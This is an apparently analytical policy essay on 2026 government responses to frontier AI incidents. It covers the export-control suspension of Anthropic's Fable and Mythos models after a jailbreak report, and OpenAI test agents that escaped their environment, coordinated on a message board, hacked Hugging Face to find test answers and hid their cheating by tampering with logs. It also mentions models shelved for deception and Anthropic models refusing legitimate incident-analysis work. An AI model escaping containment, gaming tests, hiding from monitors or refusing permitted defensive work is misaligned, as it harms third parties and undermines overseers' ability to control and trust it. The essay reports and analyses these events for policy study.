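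The order fit export law poorly. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access to software, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this amounts to releasing the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order's legal basis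 at least plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June.

The use of export law also explains why a limit on some users became a halt for all. Export law restricts access by nationality, because handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Nationality is much harder to check than location, which a website can usually estimate from a user's internet connection. It is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The letter allowed an American criminal to use Fable but shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time (Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*).

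### Back online in stages

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it.

On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released a preview of its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners, each of which the government had approved. Two White House offices had asked it to start with a small group. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the models to the public on 9 July with the government's approval. Its chief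 executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026).

Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter lists three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks in its models and deal with them
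- to work with the government on standards for these models and future ones
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

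Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. By contrast, Cruise had a right to a hearing after California suspended its permits.

### How serious was the flaw?

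The government's case for the suspension rested on what the underlying model could do. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos broke into nearly all of the agency's classified systems, and that it did not take weeks. An official later told the Associated Press that this was a test and that the model found flaws within hours, but the official did not say it had exploited them that quickly (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026)). Either account would alarm anyone responsible for protecting those systems.

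David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past the safeguards separating Fable from the full abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)).

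Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Its later tests supported this. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested could write the same demonstration code. One of the eight, Kimi K2.7, came from a Chinese company, and American export law could not stop that company from offering it. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

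These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions within two days.

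Even if the vulnerabilities Amazon found were trivial, the government could reasonably worry that the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic thought and that the next person might get much further. Anthropic answered that it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon had got into that margin without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it. Testers had to see how far the same technique could go, because the vulnerabilities Amazon had already found couldn't settle the question.

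### Did earlier disputes shape the order?

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. Sacks had accused it of scaring people into supporting regulation that would benefit it. When the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

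The way the dispute ended suggests that personal relations mattered. Wingrove and Metz report that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead, and Lutnick addressed the June letters lifting the restrictions to Brown. In September Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). That sounds more like a judgement of loyalty than of software, although "what we asked" could refer to the new safeguards. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling makes retaliation easier to believe, but it concerned another department and an earlier decision.

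The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence that it wasn't acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Altman was on much better terms with the administration, yet the government also restricted his company's model, because it had "Mythos-like" capability. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after launching. The request also came two weeks after the order, when officials had a reason to look consistent. But OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month and agreed to the limits, so favouritism may not be the reason it was treated more gently.

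Another earlier dispute, over security, probably mattered more. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, then told them that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut the company off when officials asked, but the NSA was already urging emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, the company that reported the jailbreak.

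If that report is right, it explains two features of the order that the jailbreak does not. The order covered Mythos 5, whose users were already allowed to do what Fable's safeguards blocked. It was also an export control, which suits a worry about foreign access better than one about weak safeguards. Distrust over the list is a legitimate reason to raise p, as Cruise's omission was for California's DMV, but resentment over the Pentagon contract is not. No public evidence shows how much each contributed.

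### What the government knew on 12 June

Anthropic said that Fable reached hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them each lost ten cents' worth of benefit a day by having to use another model, C was $20 million a day. Suppose the harm to avoid was an attack like NotPetya, malware that did roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017, and that the suspension would prevent half of the attacks that Fable might enable. Under the decision rule, these rough numbers make the suspension worthwhile if each day of open access had more than a 0.4% chance of enabling such an attack.

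An official who believed that anyone could now use the full abilities of Mythos might well have put the chance that high. But if the jailbreak gave attackers only what GPT-5.5 already offered, the suspension would have prevented almost nothing, because they could have used GPT-5.5 instead. In that case e would be close to zero, and no realistic value of p could justify the suspension.

The decision therefore depended on a question that the government could have answered quickly by repeating Amazon's test on other public models. The Commerce Department has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. A pause of a few days would have been reasonable while CAISI checked Anthropic's claim and tried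 to extend the technique, but an indefinite order that took effect the same day was much harder to justify.

A milder measure was probably available too. Fable already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have temporarily widened that filter and kept the model running for everyone not working on software. Ninety minutes was too short to design and test such a change. If Amodei saw the evidence and refused even a brief pause, as the administration says, Anthropic shares the blame for the result. Anthropic says the call included no details, which would make the refusal easier to understand, and no public record shows which account is right.

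The suspension also included Mythos 5, which some users were using to find and repair flaws in important American systems before attackers found them. They had to do without it for two weeks. If officials were worried about particular foreign organisations, they could have asked Anthropic to cut off their access, which had worked with the South Korean company.

On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction because it was too broad and lasted too long. Officials had good reason to intervene, and they may have had classified evidence that would justify a stronger response than the public evidence does. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI's role. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked for the technical evidence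 and asked whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Outsiders can't check Kessler's answer without that evidence.

### What had changed by 30 June

By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Continuing the suspension would have prevented very little harm, so Lutnick was right to lift it.

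The government could have reached that conclusion sooner. If CAISI also thought highly of the old safeguards, most of the reassurance came from testing them and little from the 18 days offline. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users will have to put up with this for as long as the classifier stays in place, even though it is meant to prevent something that weaker models already do.

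Anthropic's commitments on early testing and reporting are probably worth more, because they apply to future models whose safeguards might fail badly. For nearly two years, Anthropic had already let the government test its models before release, so only the additional access counts as a gain from the order.

The limits on GPT-5.6 were more proportionate. They lasted 13 days, and no one lost a tool they already relied on. But the government's request was less voluntary than it looked. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

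### Italy's block of ChatGPT and the blocks of Grok

Other governments have also forced a widely used AI service offline for a few weeks.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the order came from | United States | Italy | Indonesia and Malaysia |
| Dates | 12–30 June 2026 | 30 March–28 April 2023 | From 10 January to 1 February 2026 in Indonesia, 11–23 January in Malaysia |
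| Legal ground | Export controls | EU data protection law | National rules on prohibited and obscene online content |
| Who lost access | Everyone, worldwide | People in Italy | People in the two countries |
| What the company changed | New classifier, earlier government testing | Privacy notices, a way to refuse the use of one's data in training, age checks | Limits on editing pictures of real people |

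Although a data breach prompted Italy's order, most of the data protection authority's objections concerned OpenAI's normal practices. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training its models on them, and did not check users' ages. In April the authority published the changes it wanted, and OpenAI made enough of them to return on the 28th of that month.

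The privacy violations were real but had gone on for months, so stopping the service for four weeks prevented little immediate harm. The block also caused fairly little disruption. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass internet blocks. An order to make the same changes by a deadline or pay a fine might have achieved as much. But the block gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry, and the changes benefited people outside Italy too.

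The case for blocking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was stronger. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began using it to undress women and children in photographs. The harm was already happening in public, so p was close to 1. Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI two notices in early January and blocked Grok when the companies relied mainly on users to report the images. The Philippines also blocked it for several days. Users lost little because they had plenty of other chatbots.

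X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Britain and California had opened investigations that week, so we can't credit the change to the national blocks on Grok alone. The blocks also covered more than the image tools that caused the problem. But a national regulator can usually block only a whole website, and the company had declined to switch off the dangerous function when it had the chance.

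The Italian and Malaysian authorities both told the companies what to change. Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited a risk from foreign military intelligence but did not explain how Fable would contribute to it. Six days later, members of Congress were still asking what Anthropic had to do to end the restrictions.

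## What have the frontier AI incidents since July 2026 changed?

Nine days after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, AI models that OpenAI was testing began breaking into another company's systems. The June suspension had followed a jailbreak that harmed nobody. The OpenAI incident had a victim but led to no public order to stop anything. By early December 2026, several states were investigating OpenAI, the company had changed how it tests its models, and members of Congress had proposed more than half a dozen bills, none of which had become law.

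### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but some did. They guessed that Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, who runs the evaluation group METR, that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the break-in.

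The companies disclosed in stages what had happened. The table combines the chronology in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) with the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and the internet without permission |
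| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads the company to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

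The direct harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. OpenAI later added that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. One Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

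The June suspension may have made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but these refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, so the staff switched to an open Chinese model. Anthropic had tightened Fable's safeguards less than two weeks earlier to get the suspension lifted, though the old safeguards might also have blocked the work.

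The break-in matters mainly as evidence of what could happen next time. Agents attacked a real company for days without any person telling them to, and their developer did not notice until six days after the attack ended.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered it?

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order an AI company to shut down a model. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is timestamped 13 July, three days before the public heard of the break-in and eight days before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible, although *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's admission.

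Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a similar history. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner released a draft on 29 June and cited Hugging Face when he introduced the bill on 21 July. The bill's full title refers to access and "nondiscriminatory transfer", which have little to do with hacking. Both bills fit Kingdon's account, in which a crisis gives politicians a chance to promote proposals they already have.

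The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a system and cut off its users, and they would have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. If the homeland security secretary found that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response from the company. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

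The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system from whatever monitors it or could shut it down
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend

There is no sign that the Hugging Face break-in met the second test, but it seems to have met the last two. Painter testified that the agents had spent days hiding their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

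However, the bill counts such events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The exclusion arguably stopped applying when they left the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's live systems.

OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably answer that the bill also excludes "other" structured testing, which it does not define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, the other kind presumably includes testing in an uncontrolled one. A court might still decide that breaking into a stranger's computers is not testing in any ordinary sense, but the bill does not clearly cover the incident that its supporters used to promote it.

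The law might have covered the earlier warning signs, because the message board and the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff saw in late May arose during model training rather than testing. If the law had been in force and the department had treated these events as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. OpenAI could have replied that it was not yet "aware" of an incident, since the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the message board was.

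A kill switch would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, and began doing so on 19 July, once it knew about the problem. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The bill doesn't require such monitoring. In the decision rule, e for the Kill Switch Act is therefore low for this kind of incident, though it could be much higher for one that unfolds slowly or that a company refuses to stop.

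The bill improves on the export-control letter the government sent to Anthropic in June because it specifies what justifies an order and requires a report to Congress. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and then go to a federal appeals court, although the order would stay in force meanwhile. Congress could fix the testing exclusion by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system reaches a computer the tester has no permission to use.

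### Investigations and a hearing

State officials acted first. On 4 August, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve evidence and warning that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (State attorneys general, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that California served one at the start of October and mentions press accounts of a widening investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. Delaware's subpoena became public in November. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, notes that the state had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

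Congress mostly wrote letters until September. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter that raised doubts about how much OpenAI had disclosed. It cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation and supplied data from only one week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and suspected that the company had known about the site since June.

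These are the most serious allegations about OpenAI's handling of the incident, because outsiders depended on the company for almost everything they knew, as California's DMV had depended on Cruise. OpenAI behaved better than Cruise in one respect, by identifying itself within two days of its first alert, when Hugging Face still did not know whom to blame. But if OpenAI withheld data from its own investigators, officials should raise p for incidents that outsiders have not seen. According to Blumenthal's letter, one employee told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

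The Senate inquiry began on 10 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a disaster management subcommittee, sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless". His letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was greater than 10%. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* attributes the backlash to a former Anthropic researcher, who said the leading companies knew AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

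Hawley had known about the break-in for seven weeks by then. OpenAI's August report gave him new facts, and the researchers' warnings gave him a reason to think those facts mattered. The warnings are about H, the size of the harm. The theft of test answers in the Hugging Face incident doesn't confirm a 10% chance of human extinction, and anyone who already accepts that figure hardly needs the incident to justify strong regulation.

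At the hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed mainly about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet would let AI agents operate without controls. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. The company told Roll Call that its invitation had arrived only the Friday before (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

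### Who should pay?

The hearing's main subject was liability, because it is unclear whether anyone is liable for the break-in under existing law. American hacking law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and lawyers debating whether to use that law, consumer-protection rules or something new. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence and product-liability claims might work, but courts would take time to sort them out. He favoured strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

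A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is already testing the existing law. On 29 September it sued OpenAI under California's computer-access statute, seeking a court order that would forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced their own response, the AI Agent Accountability Act, around 1 October. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would amend the federal hacking law to make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. People who use agents would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Both state attorneys general and federal prosecutors could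 bring cases.

This bill fits the July incident much better than the Kill Switch Act does. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it plainly knew that they could. The dispute would be about whether its precautions were reasonable, and a court would hear that the monitoring software was not running. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not punish anyone for the July incident. It would also do little about a harm too large for any company to pay for, since a bankrupt developer can't compensate its victims.

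Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate measure that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A milder House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the standards agency NIST publish guidelines for securing AI agents (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### The three larger bills

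By December, three more ambitious proposals were before Congress. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Would it have reached the July tests? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator's evaluations covered models still in development |
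| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Probably not through approval, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | Yes, on both counts |

The July incidents showed that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it, and the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing that problem. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it had only one Republican backer.

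None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, a bipartisan House draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The break-in may have contributed to this change, though the June draft and the three proposals have different sponsors.

### What binds anyone

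Most of what officials produced between July and December creates no obligation.

| Response | Legal effect by early December |
|---|---|
| Bills in Congress | None, and any that Congress has not passed lapse in early January 2027, when its term ends |
| Letters from senators, House members and attorneys general | None by themselves |
| White House accord of 29 September | None, although Trump called it "morally binding" |
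| Private lawsuit in California | None unless the court grants an order |
| Subpoenas from Alabama, California and Delaware | OpenAI has to respond or challenge them in court |

The accord was the administration's main response. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for companies to set up four levels of checks on their work, including outside testing and independent board-level supervision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". Trump also signed an executive order that day which, unlike the accord, has legal force within the government. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

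The government's existing scheme for reviewing new models would not have helped either. It is voluntary, and *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes it as a review before release, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which was never going to be released.

### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI's own measures were much stronger than anything the government required of it. In July, the company announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026). It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. By 26 August some of this work was resuming, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at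 least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in such training or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This was a freeze in the same sense as Uber's and Cruise's, and like Uber's it stopped work that had no customers yet. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the break-in, on sale. That seems right, because the test versions ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same test. Withdrawing the product would have prevented little harm and inconvenienced many people.

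OpenAI's next decisions give mixed evidence of whether it has become more cautious. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as "less monitorable" than earlier models, and Blumenthal asked why it did so weeks after its agents had evaded their monitors. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

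Shelving a finished model is expensive for a company with strong competitors, so it is good evidence that the test results affected OpenAI's decision. It is weaker evidence that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was safe when OpenAI released it in November, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to publish about them. An outside evaluator with full access could have told the public whether the fault was gone or OpenAI had merely become more willing to accept it.

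### Does "rogue" hide who was responsible?

Much of the coverage said that OpenAI's models "went rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), published the day after the company's disclosure, is one example. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach objects that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

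OpenAI's own account gives the objection a lot of support. People at the company chose to run the tests without monitoring or the usual safeguards, and restarted them in July after agents caused an outage. Staff had seen warning signs in May, but nobody with the authority to stop the work acted on them. The New York Times reported on 29 September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The word "rogue" suggests that the agents alone were at fault, much as blaming an inattentive driver drew attention away from the design of Autopilot.

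But management decisions can't explain everything. OpenAI told the agents to solve a test, not to attack another company, recruit one another or disguise what they had done. Only about 7% of the 10,000 agents took part in the break-in, so the test conditions made such behaviour possible but not inevitable. If investigators examine only the missing safeguards, companies will build better barriers but keep training models that look for ways around them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them.

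Asking why the models behaved this way also leads back to OpenAI, which trained them. The word is best avoided for legal purposes. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care needs to know what the developer could foresee and what it did about it. An agent's misconduct is part of that evidence and does not excuse the developer.

### The November outages

Attribution was even harder in November 2026, when outages hit airlines, banks and Microsoft. The homeland security secretary's first statement and a later account differ on the cause. According to the later account, security patches that companies had installed in a hurry caused the outages.

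That explanation is plausible. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, with no attacker involved. But even if hurried patches were the cause, AI could still have contributed. Models now find software flaws faster than people can, so companies have less time to test each repair before attackers exploit the flaw.

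The possible causes call for different responses. If an AI system attacked the companies, the government should identify that system and restrict it. If companies rushed their patches because AI had uncovered the flaws, restricting a model afterward would achieve little, and it would be better to release patches in stages and warn companies before flaws become public. If the outages resulted from an ordinary mistake, they have no bearing on AI policy. It is still unclear which of these happened, why the companies were in a hurry, and whether all the outages had the same cause.

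Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would decide whether a covered incident has occurred. Outages at airlines and banks can easily do more than $100 million of damage, so an early mistake about the cause could lead to an order against the wrong company, and the order would stay in force while that company appealed. The bill should require the secretary to publish, within days, the evidence linking the company to the incident, and to withdraw the order if that evidence proves wrong.

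### Is five months too long?

Congress had less than five months to act between Hugging Face's disclosure and early December, and that period included the August recess and the midterm elections. That is a short time by its own standards, since it took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Australia's parliament passed its law on violent videos in 20 days, but did not define one of the law's central terms.

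Legislating quickly would have been a mistake in this case too. The most readily available bill in July was the Kill Switch Act, which might not have covered the break-in and would probably not have prevented it. Congress learned in late August that the main gap had been in monitoring, and in September that the agents' activity had been wider than OpenAI first disclosed. A law that took account of both findings could hardly have passed by December, so the lack of a comprehensive statute reflects the normal pace of legislation.

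A narrower measure, requiring the leading companies to monitor all such tests and report every escape, did not need to wait. By 26 August it was public that OpenAI had software to catch its agents but had not been running it on the tests. Suppose the requirement would cost the companies $10 million a year and prevent half of the escapes that might grow into a $10 billion attack like NotPetya. It would then be worthwhile if the chance of such an attack exceeded 0.2% a year. After July, as companies disclosed further cases in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites, it was hard to argue that the chance was below 0.2%.

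The White House could have asked for these two commitments on 29 September without help from Congress. It had the heads of the main companies together, and OpenAI had explained what went wrong five weeks earlier. Instead, it settled for a page of general principles that the companies would enforce on themselves. Given what it knew by then, that was an underreaction, although state reporting laws such as California's cover part of the gap. Congress has a better excuse for now, but that excuse will be much weaker if the next session also ends without a law requiring companies to monitor internal tests and report escapes.

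## Can AI policy wait for a warning shot?

A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act against a larger danger. Many people who worry about extreme risks from AI expect governments to do little until one happens, since lawmakers have often regulated a technology only after it hurt someone. Whether governments should wait depends on how much they would learn by waiting, and on whether a warning shot would come in time and lead to a sensible response.

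The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks and their remedies arrives. Rules adopted early may do nothing or make matters worse, but waiting leaves people exposed to the risks.

### The case for waiting

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case for patience. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and they expect people to keep control of it.

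They reject using cost-benefit calculations like the decision rule to assess catastrophic AI risk, because nobody has a sound way to estimate p. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from a long record of similar accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Catastrophic AI risk has neither a record nor an exact model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

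Waiting can sometimes settle such a question. In early 2025 astronomers estimated a chance of about 2% that an asteroid called YR4 would hit Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its developers' intentions, in the same category, because the true risk may be zero and research could help establish whether it is.

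Rules written too early may also lock in the wrong categories. Lawmakers tend to label whole fields such as insurance or hiring as high-risk, although AI in those fields may do anything from rejecting a claim to reading a scanned form. If a law distinguishes only between automated decisions and human ones, companies have no reason to develop kinds of oversight that fall in between.

A more serious mistake would be to defend against the wrong danger. Keeping powerful models in a few hands may help if the main threat is an AI that nobody can control. But if the main threat is people misusing ordinary AI, the same policy takes useful tools away from defenders and leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), gives an example from the 1990s, when the US government restricted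 exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of a technology that improved through failure. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Uber and Cruise took more risks and left the business. Narayanan and Kapoor think the difference in caution caused the difference in outcomes, because the public can easily trace a crash to a company, which may then lose its reputation or its permit. They accept that this did not happen with social media, where the causes of harm are much harder to establish, and that it won't happen with some uses of AI either.

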